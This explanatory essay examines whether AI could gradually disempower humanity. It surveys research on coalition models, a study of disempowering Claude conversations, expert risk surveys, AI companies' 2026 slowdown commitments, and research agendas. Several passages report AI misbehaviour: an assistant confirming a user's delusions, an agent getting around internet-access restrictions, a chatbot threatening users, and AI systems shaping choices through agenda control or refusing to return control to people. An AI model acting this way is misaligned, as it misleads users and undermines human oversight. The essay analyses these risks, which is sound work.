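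The theory is also hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues say that harmful customs which last usually bring some compensating benefit, but an ingenious researcher could find such a benefit in almost any custom that survived. Testing the claim requires studies that predict in advance which customs will die out.

People probably get more protection from noticing harm and changing their minds than from harmful habits dying out along with the people who have them. Many smokers quit after doctors linked cigarettes to lung cancer, long before smoking could have wiped out any community. People could still protect themselves this way in a world full of AI systems if they still had honest information and some control over what they did.

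The evidence that selection has made culture good for people is weak. It supports only the narrower claim that an idea carried by people can't outlive all of them, a limit that AI could remove.

### Would people let it happen?

Even if being needed has protected people, they might fight to keep that protection. Jedlička, who predicts organised resistance, argued in August 2026 that gradual scenarios make the future look too smooth. He attributes this to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. In his view, people organise around what they expect AI to do, which changes how governments and companies develop and use it.

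Jedlička gives several reasons to expect conflict. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. Hollywood writers demanded protection from AI in their 2023 contract dispute. He thinks the workers now at risk may resist more effectively because many are skilled professionals who are better able to organise. He also expects some people to grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others feel that AI limits their freedom and rebel against it.

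Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of a technological breakthrough. For example, if enough voters believed that machines were about to make them powerless, they might elect a government that closed the data centres, and their belief would then have helped to prevent that outcome.

Part of this criticism applies better to another model that Jedlička discusses alongside the 2025 paper, in which Ishizaki and Sugiyama explicitly assume that nothing outside will disrupt progress. Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest and revolution in the 2025 paper, and argue that automated surveillance and force could defeat them. Jedlička is right that the paper gives this very little space, considering how much depends on it.

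Jedlička's examples also fit the claim that people have power when others need them. The Hollywood writers could bargain because studios needed scripts. The textile workers had less success, and Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. The British government sent soldiers against them, who could have refused to go.

Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that some paths could end in the kind of disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe, and that a failed uprising could strengthen those already in power. Events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. He does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

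His paper therefore seriously weakens the case for a smooth timeline, but not the claim about dependence. Resistance could keep AI from replacing most people, in which case that claim would never be tested under the hardest conditions. Resistance could also succeed in only some countries. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's labour protections and welfare systems might help it absorb job losses better than the United States. If Europe kept its people in work and remained rich enough to defend itself, disempowerment would not be global. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to put any state that made that choice at a severe disadvantage, but they don't show that the choice would be impossible.

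## Can a loss of human influence be modelled and observed?

Oil states and old monarchies suggest what can happen when a government needs its people less, but they aren't evidence of whether people are losing influence to AI now. To find out, researchers need a measurable definition of influence. They published several early attempts at one in 2026.

### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory to study how groups make decisions. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes social choice theory as the study of how to combine voters' possibly conflicting preferences into a compromise.

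Moon and Boudreaux model decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a choice if they all agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if the loss of any one member would end this power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether their members are people or AI systems.

Suppose five councillors decide planning applications by majority vote. Any three can decide an application, and there are ten possible groups of three. The table shows how this changes as AI enters the process in different ways.

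| Arrangement | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | Coalitions with only people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five councillors | 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Two councillors removed | 2 of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two AI members added to the five | 4 of 7 | 35 | 5 |
| Six AI members added to the five | 6 of 11 | 462 | 0 |
| Five councillors vote on an AI system's shortlist | 3 of 5 | 10 | 10 |

Moon and Boudreaux call the removal of people from decisions "human disenfranchisement". If the council gives two councillors' work to software and abolishes their seats, any two of the remaining three can decide, so the minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two. Every coalition still consists entirely of people, so checking only for AI members would miss the change.

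In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the group that makes decisions. If the council of five adds two AI members, three councillors who agree can no longer decide a question without a fourth vote. If it adds six, the AI members can together outvote all five councillors on any question.

AI systems can also gain influence through agenda control, shaping the options that people see. Suppose four of the five councillors would like a library on an empty site, but their AI assistant shortlists only a car park and a swimming pool. The councillors choose the car park by three votes to two. The last row of the table is the same as the first, although the assistant has ruled out the library. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three routes, because people don't know about the options they never see.

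An assistant may not need to hide an option to influence a vote. Suppose one of three councillors prefers the library, then the pool, then the car park. The second prefers the pool, then the car park, then the library, and the third prefers the car park, then the library, then the pool. If they vote first between the library and the pool, the library wins but then loses to the car park. If they start with the pool and the car park, the pool wins but then loses to the library. As long as they vote sincerely, whoever sets the order can choose the result.

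An auditor could detect the missing library by working out what it would take to get one built. It would take three councillors and the assistant, so no coalition can get a library built without the assistant. But the auditor must first know that someone proposed a library.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. This description would also fit a human dictator, or a jury that can decide only if all twelve members agree, so interpreting the end state requires knowing the coalition's size and what kind of members it has.

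Counting coalitions can also miss members who always vote alike. The two AI members on the seven-seat council might be copies of the same model. If the pair voted by a single coin toss and the other five councillors each tossed their own coin, the pair would get its way 81% of the time, because it would lose only when at least four of the five opposed it. Each of the other councillors would get their way 62.5% of the time.

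Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. These signs need careful interpretation. If doctors override only 1% of a system's recommendations, the system may be excellent or the doctors may be too busy to check. A hospital could find out by putting deliberately wrong recommendations into simulated cases and counting how many the doctors catch.

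In June 2026, RAND was still developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Until someone carries out such audits in real institutions, people can use the model of human influence to look for losses, but it provides no evidence of how much influence they have lost.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

Another study, *Who's in Charge?*, looked at individuals. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Its four authors include two Anthropic researchers and two co-authors of the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

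They consider a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly tell her that the land is degraded scrub, or pressure her into accepting that economic needs matter more than wildlife. Or she might still value the forest but, short of time, submit a comment drafted by the assistant that doesn't express her position.

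A conversation rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable version then rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. A conversation had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality if, for example, the assistant confirmed the user's delusion about a government plot.

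This was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,100. The rate is low, but the researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind.

They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users had acted on the assistant's advice or sent messages it had drafted, and often regretted it, some saying "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never tell the assistant.

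The model could also have rated some conversations too high. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a conversation counts towards that figure even if the model called it severe and the person called it moderate. Severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate would matter. If the model wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%.

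The researchers looked for changes over time in a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They don't know why, but Claude may have changed, users may have come to trust it more, or different people may have started leaving feedback.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, and companies use people's preferences to train assistants. The researchers also found that a model used to score answers in Anthropic-style training sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score, even though its own training had aimed at helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Companies could therefore make the problem worse by giving users what they like, though some users may sincerely want to defer.

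### Why personal deference says little about institutions

*Who's in Charge?* treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than the problem it measures. It links the two through the competition it expects between people who use assistants and people who don't, but it doesn't test for this competition in the conversations it studies.

The definition of situational disempowerment separates a person's situation from the state of the world. A miner who has lost his job to a machine is not situationally disempowered if he understands what happened, knows what he values and acts accordingly, even if neither the company nor the government needs him any more. A judge who asks Claude whether her boyfriend loves her may be badly disempowered in her personal life, even though nobody can send a defendant to prison without her.

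Across subjects, deference also does not seem to rise with the replacement of workers. Software development made up about 40% of use and is one of the fields where AI has taken over the most work, but less than 1% of conversations about it had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle. A programmer can hand over nearly all her coding without being deceived about anything.

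The sample also consists of consumer conversations, so it can't show how a bank uses AI to decide on loans. It includes no comparison between Claude and human advisers such as friends, priests and fortune tellers, whose bad advice people have long followed.

Individual deference could still affect institutions if many people defer in the same direction. Suppose 30% of voters ask the same assistant about an election, and its answers move one in 50 of them from one party to the other. Then 0.6% of all votes change sides and the margin shifts by 1.2 percentage points, which could decide a close election. To detect this, researchers would need to know how people voted as well as what they asked.

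### What the experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

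One of the risks was "loss of human agency", in which 127 of the 272 experts claimed expertise. Experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause various levels of harm by late 2030, up to a catastrophe. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

Experts did not rate loss of human agency among the five most severe risks. When they assumed that governments and organisations would take cost-effective precautions, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for only five risks, which again did not include loss of human agency. No risk fell below 5%, so the average estimate for loss of human agency was between 5% and 10%.

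Experts were more worried about AI concentrating power in a few hands. They gave this an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe without new precautions and an 11% chance with them. This gives some support to Davidson's view that people should worry more about who controls AI than about everyone losing control of it. The comparison is rough because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so partly different groups rated the two risks.

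The question also fits gradual disempowerment poorly. It groups together delegating key decisions, feeling disempowered and becoming mentally weaker as lost agency. Its scale of harm covers deaths, money, rights and democracy, but has no category for losing influence over an economy that keeps growing. A process that takes 30 years could also be well under way in 2030 without having caused a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may more easily imagine a security disaster reaching the thresholds than a gradual social change doing so.

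They also warn that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The results show what concerned specialists believed in late 2025, not how much influence anyone had lost.

### Delegated work and workers' leverage

Some companies and statistical agencies publish figures relevant to how much work people have handed over to AI systems. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from below 1% in February.

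This is a very fast change in a field that affects every other use of AI. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude does this work under human supervision. The index also measures who leads a piece of work, not who decides whether to do it. An AI system could lead every experiment at a company whose managers still choose the research programme and can cancel it. In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, the coalition that decides what to build might still consist entirely of people.

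The employment figures are also hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though the wider labour market had seen nothing similar. If companies hire fewer beginners, they may later lack experienced staff to replace or check their AI systems. But the gap could have causes besides AI, and it doesn't show that young people have lost political influence.

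Workers' share of American income is also at a record low, but it was falling long before AI. Even a fall clearly caused by AI would be an imperfect measure of workers' leverage. Suppose a port automates everything except its cranes, and wages drop from 50% of revenue to 2%. The ten crane operators can still shut down the port. If the port then automates the cranes, wages fall by only another two percentage points, but the workers lose that power.

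Political statistics raise a different problem, because they can show a decline that has little to do with AI. According to *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, the share of people living in democracies fell from 52% in 2016 (3.9 billion of 7.5 billion) to 28% in 2024 (2.3 billion of 8.2 billion). AI systems did little of any government's work in those years, so they can't explain much of the decline. Someone who started measuring in 2026 and found a further decline would have to show that it wasn't just a continuation of the earlier one before attributing it to AI.

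These figures would be more informative if researchers tracked them together in the same places. If being needed protects people, their influence should fall most where institutions have replaced most of their work, and it should fall after the replacement. A decline in everything at once would fit many other explanations.

### Could AI companies agree to slow down?

The bargaining described in the earlier argument is easier to observe, because several AI companies discussed slowing down in 2026. Like either of the two insurers, a developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, as Saeri and colleagues point out.

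In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The bargaining argument predicts this of a company that expects its rivals to keep developing.

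The subject came up again in July with a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate too. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026), Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

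The exchange shows that one rival can get another to follow a public commitment within days. Evaluators could also help to verify a later deal to slow down. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a product. The second commitment, to a common pace, would be the real test of the companies, and neither made it alone.

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

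On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these limits how fast a company may develop its next model. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment, which may be a weak deterrent when there are profits in being first.

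On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The United States and China had agreed in September to hold talks about AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The talks could lead to an agreement, but they don't yet require either country to give anything up.

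Companies can also slow down without a deal. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This suggests that competition does not always prevent a pause. But OpenAI was responding to a failure of its own systems, which could have harmed the company as well as outsiders. A pause for that reason is easier to justify to investors than a pause because of what AI might do to society over several decades.

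So far, the year's events fit two explanations. Either all the companies would prefer a slower race but can't make a binding agreement, which would be a bargaining failure, or some of them and the American government don't want a slower race. Zuckerberg's and Trump's statements support the second explanation, though negotiators may hide their willingness to compromise. The first explanation would gain support if every major company said it would accept specific limits once the others did, and they still failed to agree.

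The experts in the Delphi study estimated that competitive dynamics had almost a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe without precautions, and a 7% chance with them. But Saeri and colleagues chose not to specify any precautions, and the experts didn't say which ones they had in mind.

Even a successful agreement would leave the 2025 argument mostly untested, because it wouldn't show whether governments and companies would keep serving people they no longer needed. It could delay the point at which they stop needing people, and give people time to prepare.

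### What would show that the loss was permanent?

A government may rely heavily on AI and still be able to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore calls for separate evidence that people have handed authority to AI, that they have lost influence, and that they can't regain it. People might delegate many decisions but keep the right to take them back, as well as the institutions and alternatives they would need to do so.

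Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover. The AI systems would have control and might not return it. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And removing AI from many connected institutions could be very costly and complicated.

Skills are probably the easiest of these to test. Suppose a tax office switches off its AI systems for one week every year and asks its staff to process returns by hand. In the first year they complete 70% of the usual number. Five years later they complete 15%, and the office estimates that it would need three years to train enough people to reach 70% again. That would be good evidence that the office's ability to work without AI was becoming harder to restore, even if taxpayers had noticed no change in the service. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess their ability to reverse course in roughly this way.

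Two economic models differ on how far skills are likely to fall. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, people who work out their own problems also add a little to shared knowledge. For example, a mechanic who spends an afternoon finding a strange fault might describe it to other mechanics. If AI tells each mechanic what to do, each saves an afternoon, but shared knowledge stops growing and may decay. According to a summary from MIT, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, while very accurate AI makes them worse off. Shared knowledge also has a critical threshold, so the damage could speed up suddenly after years of slow decline.

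In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) model a junior researcher who chooses between a short project with an early reward and a longer one with a larger reward later. AI helps her succeed while she is unskilled but stops her from learning by doing. It can lead her to choose the short project, but under some conditions she acquires more skill than she would have without it. The model doesn't establish what will happen to real workers, but it shows that heavy use of AI is not enough evidence to conclude that people are losing the ability to manage without it.

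The tax office's staff might also have the skills to pass the annual test, but the people or AI systems in charge might refuse to let them take over for good. The most direct evidence would therefore come from a serious attempt to reverse delegation. Suppose a country's parliament votes to return decisions about disability benefits to human officials. If officials are making those decisions two years later, the country could still reverse at least this much delegation. If they aren't because there are too few trained staff, the shortage might take a few years to fix. It would be more worrying if AI systems had stopped carrying out parliament's instructions, or if the ministry had ignored the law and no court, voter or striking worker could make it obey.

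One such failure would not show that humanity had lost its influence for good, because another country might succeed or the same parliament might try again. Repeated failures across several countries and kinds of institution would be much stronger evidence. By then, however, the people who had collected it might be unable to act on it.

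## Should the argument change what researchers work on?

Critch had already turned his worry about risks involving many parties into practical advice in November 2020 by rating ten areas of AI research. He scored each area out of ten for how much new work in it would help with existential safety, which he defined as preventing AI from posing risks as morally serious as human extinction. He also scored how much a researcher would learn from the work and how neglected the area was. He calls the scores entirely subjective.

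| Research area | What researchers try to do | Help with existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Make people and companies answerable for what their AI systems do | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Make a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Use algorithms to turn many people's wishes into one decision | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
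| Fairness | Stop systems from treating people unfairly | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | Design how people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Stop a system from doing damage while it pursues a goal | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Work out the mathematics of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several systems together by trial and error | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
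| Preference learning | Teach systems what people want | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to new conditions | Keep systems reliable when their surroundings change | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Preference learning is central to alignment research, but Critch gave it one of the two lowest scores for existential safety. He expected companies to fund it anyway, because they need to know what customers want to sell to them. He thought more research would mostly bring powerful systems to market sooner and leave governments less time to agree on treaties about using them. He thought the same of most alignment research.

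He wanted researchers to prepare for the demands that governments and the public would make of AI companies over the next 10 to 30 years. Suppose a parliament wants banks to explain every loan their software refuses. The banks can call the law unreasonable if nobody knows how to produce such explanations, but that excuse is much weaker if a university group has already published a method that works.

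### What Critch wanted computer scientists to study

Critch recommended multi-agent reinforcement learning mainly for its educational value, because researchers see firsthand how hard it is to make a group of AI systems behave well. He gave it only 2 for existential safety because he expected companies to use the results to run fleets of fast-moving machines. He thought the most useful projects were those that get competing systems to cooperate, which could prevent destructive conflicts. But he warned that this work could leave people "gradually disenfranchised" if machines became better and faster at cooperating than people.

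A commenter who studied this kind of cooperation noticed that a single project can belong to two fields with different scores. Testing which voting rule gets a group of learning systems to cooperate, for example, is both multi-agent learning, which scores 2, and computational social choice, which scores 7. The scores are therefore a poor guide to individual projects.

Critch argued for research on computational social choice because he expected companies to sell aligned AI widely as soon as they could build it. Millions of these systems would then affect one another faster than anyone could follow, so people would need other algorithms to monitor the combined result. Somebody would have to decide what those algorithms should protect and whose wishes should count. Critch thought it would be a terrible idea to leave these questions to future AI systems, because people who had never studied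 them couldn't check the answers. He admitted that computational social choice was far from ready.

On accountability, Critch compared AI companies with drug companies. A drug company that wants to make a synthetic virus must get a certificate, follow standard safety rules and let outside auditors in, even if it never plans to release the virus. When he wrote, a technology company could build a comparably dangerous AI system in private without these obligations. He hoped that researchers who worked on making software accountable would start to expect accountability from the companies that employed them.

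Another commenter complained that Critch made accountability sound good by default, even though large companies sometimes capture their regulator and use its rules to keep out competitors. Critch replied that even an imperfect law, such as the European Union's data protection regulation, establishes that the public has a say in what companies build, and legislators can improve the law later.

Critch gave agent foundations the highest score for educational value. Suppose AI systems sign a million contracts and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Each contract must be about 99.99994% safe for there to be a 55% chance that none does. A thousand trial contracts without an accident can't show that contracts are anywhere near that safe, especially if conditions change after the trial. Critch gave the field a low score for help because a better theory of decisions could also let advertisers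 manipulate people, or help someone build a powerful system that works against them.

### Which problems need technical research?

In reply, Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain even if researchers solved alignment. But he asked Critch which multi-party risks technical research could reduce.

Critch feared, for example, that society would become too complicated for people to follow. Christiano pointed out that AI systems could explain it to people and help them influence it, but building such systems is mostly a single/single problem, the kind that Critch rated lowest. Christiano considered improving institutions directly one of the most important things anyone could do, but he didn't expect this work to look much like AI research or think computer scientists were the best people for it. He also suggested making AI better at tasks that help society steer itself, such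 as drafting agreements, relative to its other abilities.

Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful loyal assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might hasten its destruction. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society, meaning that outsiders could see how they worked and check that they were beneficial and fair. A very loyal system might work out that its owner would want it to have these qualities, but he preferred not to rely on that. He thought systems that fit into society were necessary to get the risk of existential catastrophe below about 3%.

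This is only a partial answer, because it names desirable properties without showing that a lack of research is the main obstacle to achieving them. The two insurers are a clearer case. Each would keep human review if it could verify that the other was keeping it, but to verify this it needs to inspect the other's software without learning its trade secrets. Critch thought interpretability might matter most because rival companies and countries could cooperate more easily if they could see enough of how each other's systems worked.

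Christiano and Critch also disagreed about whether alignment research makes products safer or only makes them arrive sooner. Suppose a company scores a medical assistant out of ten for reliability and for speed, and releases it when the scores add up to 12. Today it scores 5 for reliability and 7 for speed. If research adds 2 points of reliability, the company might release a version that scores 7 for reliability and 5 for speed, giving patients safer advice. Christiano expected companies to behave this way. Critch expected them to wait until reliability reached a fixed level, say 8, whatever the speed, so better research would bring the release forward without making the product safer. Microsoft's release of a chatbot that threatened its users suggests that some companies don't wait, which favours Christiano's view.

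Kosoy thought priorities should depend partly on how expensive powerful AI turns out to be. If one project builds a system far stronger than any other, the public needs a say in that system or strict control over who uses it. If ordinary people's systems together are as powerful as those of companies and governments, they mainly need to be good at coordinating. The worst case for ordinary people is in between, with many powerful systems but far fewer than there are people. In that case, she expected companies and governments to leave everyone else behind unless regulators forced them to share access. She was not convinced that problems among many parties should be the main focus.

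In 2021, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah compared Critch's production web with Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He thought both stories required failures of coordination and alignment, and that largely preventing either kind of failure would make them implausible. He guessed that one more technical researcher would do more good by working on intent alignment. He had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from failed intent alignment at only about 10%, even without special efforts to prevent one, but he was also more optimistic than Critch about governance. He added that which subject a researcher found more interesting probably mattered more than this choice, and Critch strongly agreed.

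### Four kinds of work proposed in 2025

Kulveit and colleagues ask how people can keep their influence over institutions that no longer depend on them, so they want help from outside computer science, including from economists, political scientists and anthropologists. They divide the work into measuring human influence, strengthening it, limiting AI's influence, and aligning whole societies, and they think all four need progress.

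Researchers could measure the problem by recording AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. If a law firm replaces ten clerks with software today, their former wages are mostly recorded as profit, like the return on any other equipment. A separate figure would show how much income comes from AI, but not how well the economy serves people. Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is often no outside standard for judging this.

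*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly notes that if everyone uses AI to write code, they may have lost control of their software or may just be getting more done. The post recommends adding other evidence, such as interviews with users and tests of whether they can predict what a system will do. A painter who can produce the picture in her head is more empowered than someone who keeps prompting an image generator until something acceptable appears. Mathematical measures of power also have limits. Someone with a remote control for the universe would score very highly, but would gain little without knowing what the buttons did.

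Douglas, a co-lead author of the 2025 paper, published a list of research projects in May 2025. He most wished he could work on indicators himself, but warned that governments might have their own reasons for reducing people's influence. Researchers therefore need to consider who will use an indicator as well as whether it is accurate.

Governments could limit AI's influence through taxes, bans on AI systems owning property, or laws that require a person to make certain decisions. Suppose a country requires a person to approve every large investment. A fund will probably comply if the delay costs it $10,000 a year, but if the delay costs $100 million, the fund has a strong incentive to move abroad or hire someone to approve everything without review. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the more a rule costs, the harder people will try to get around it. If only some countries adopt such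 rules, the most powerful economies may become those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect these measures to serve mostly as "stopgaps". Douglas similarly calls red tape "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term".

The paper suggests strengthening people's influence with better forecasting tools, including conditional prediction markets. Suppose a town is deciding whether to let AI handle planning applications. Traders could bet on how many residents would win appeals over the next five years with the system and how many would win without it. The organisers refund bets on the option the town rejects. If traders expect 40 successful appeals without the system and 3 with it, councillors have reason to worry that residents would lose influence, although fewer appeals might also succeed because the system makes fewer mistakes.

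Giving people better tools doesn't guarantee they will use them well. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a direct democracy would necessarily serve its citizens better in the long run. If AI systems had already shaped what citizens wanted, giving citizens more power over the state would extend that influence to the state.

The most ambitious category is system-wide alignment, or "ecosystem alignment". It is difficult partly because citizens and institutions shape each other. A constitution lasts because citizens support it, and they support it partly because they grew up under it. Strengthening democracy changes only the citizens' side of this relationship. Douglas hopes for a new branch of game theory that can treat a country as an agent made of smaller agents, and could explain, for example, why the US Constitution does not lead to the centralisation of power.

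He also proposes the more practical project of simulating hundreds of AI agents and observing which ideas spread among them. Researchers could also test whether a group of agents can get out of a bad situation that no member can escape alone. The results of such experiments are hard to judge without knowing what a good society with advanced AI would look like, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a compelling vision of one. Douglas suspects people will have to wait for early, well-aligned AI systems to develop the full theory.

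His list also includes smaller projects, and he thought a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. One is to study when property rights have broken down in the past, because many economic models assume they will hold. Another is to work out how remedies for different risks conflict. For example, Douglas guesses that putting all advanced AI development in one national laboratory would reduce the pressure to race, but might make a coup easier.

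### A shorter list

In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) proposes concentrating on making sure that people have good AI advisers, and leaving the theory of how to align civilisation to those advisers. He wrote the post in about an hour and a half for people whose main worry is gradual disempowerment. He works on misaligned AI himself, because he thinks it is more likely than gradual disempowerment to leave everyone without power.

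Greenblatt first proposes a law or norm requiring AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models. A tenants' association could then buy an AI adviser that served tenants, built on the same model as the landlord's. The AI companies could earn roughly as much as before, but they would have less control over whose interests the model served. He would also pressure companies to build systems loyal to individual users, and make the public more aware of what AI can do while people still have bargaining power. He thinks most of the problem would disappear if people had aligned AI representatives early enough.

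One critic doubted that such advisers could ever help. While AI is still fairly weak, a warehouse worker and his adviser face a corporation whose lawyers have the same technology and much more skill and time. By the time AI is so good that the user's skill no longer matters, the worker may already have lost his job and his bargaining power. The critic also expected governments and companies to take over any programme that gave everyone a loyal adviser. Another commenter replied that powerful people rarely act as one group, so some would probably defend the programme against the others.

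Douglas and Greenblatt disagree most clearly about AI that works with people instead of replacing them. Developers tend to improve whatever the standard tests measure, so Douglas wants tests that score a person and an AI system working together. He thinks the period when such a pair can outperform AI alone is a crucial time to get useful things done, and so worth extending. Greenblatt thinks this would add very little time. More useful AI also attracts more investment, so the work might bring full automation sooner.

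A co-author of *The Intelligence Curse* suggested that the direction of technology is easier to change than Greenblatt assumes. He thought culture and past choices accounted for closer to 50% than 5% of the race to build independent AI agents. Another commenter estimated that full automation would provide more than 99% of the economic value. If that is right, companies are unlikely to give it up for a slightly better partnership with their staff, and tests for human-AI teams could still improve products but wouldn't keep people necessary for long.

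### What institutions have taken up

Researchers have made the most progress on measuring lost influence, through RAND's model of group decisions and the study of Claude conversations. Interest in the smaller projects has been modest. Douglas offered to comment on the first ten one-page research plans he received, and had seven when he last updated his post.

Larger organisations have mostly worked on the earlier question of how AI systems affect one another. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues that divides multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The hardware shop's three agents miscoordinated when they filled the storeroom with paint. The pricing agents of two rival shops would be colluding if they quietly kept prices high.

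In its April 2025 plan for the safety of advanced AI, Google DeepMind recognises structural risks, which arise among many people and systems and can't be prevented by fixing just one of them, but concentrates on misuse and misalignment. In December 2025, researchers at the company returned to part of the subject in a paper on "distributional AGI safety". They argue that very general abilities may first appear in a network of more limited agents, and propose keeping such agents in controlled markets with audits, reputations and human oversight.

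These projects address Critch's concerns better than they address those of Kulveit and colleagues. A well-run market for AI agents could prevent collusion and sudden crashes and still give companies no reason to keep employing people.

### Does alignment have to come first?

Mowshowitz, the blogger who welcomed the 2025 paper, divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, and if they fail, they lose. In Phase 2, they have to find a stable arrangement in which they still control the future even though AI is far more capable than they are, or plan for a future that turns out well for them without their control. He thinks the second option would be extremely hard.

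Phase 2 never begins if Phase 1 fails, but that alone is not enough reason to work on alignment first, because people have to get through both. Suppose the chance of getting through Phase 1 is 50% and the chance of then getting through Phase 2 is 10%, for a total of 5%. Raising the first chance by ten points brings the total to 6%, while raising the second by ten points brings it to 10%. If the chance for Phase 2 is instead 90%, the total starts at 45%. Raising the first chance by ten points then brings it to 54%, and raising the second by ten points brings it to 50%.

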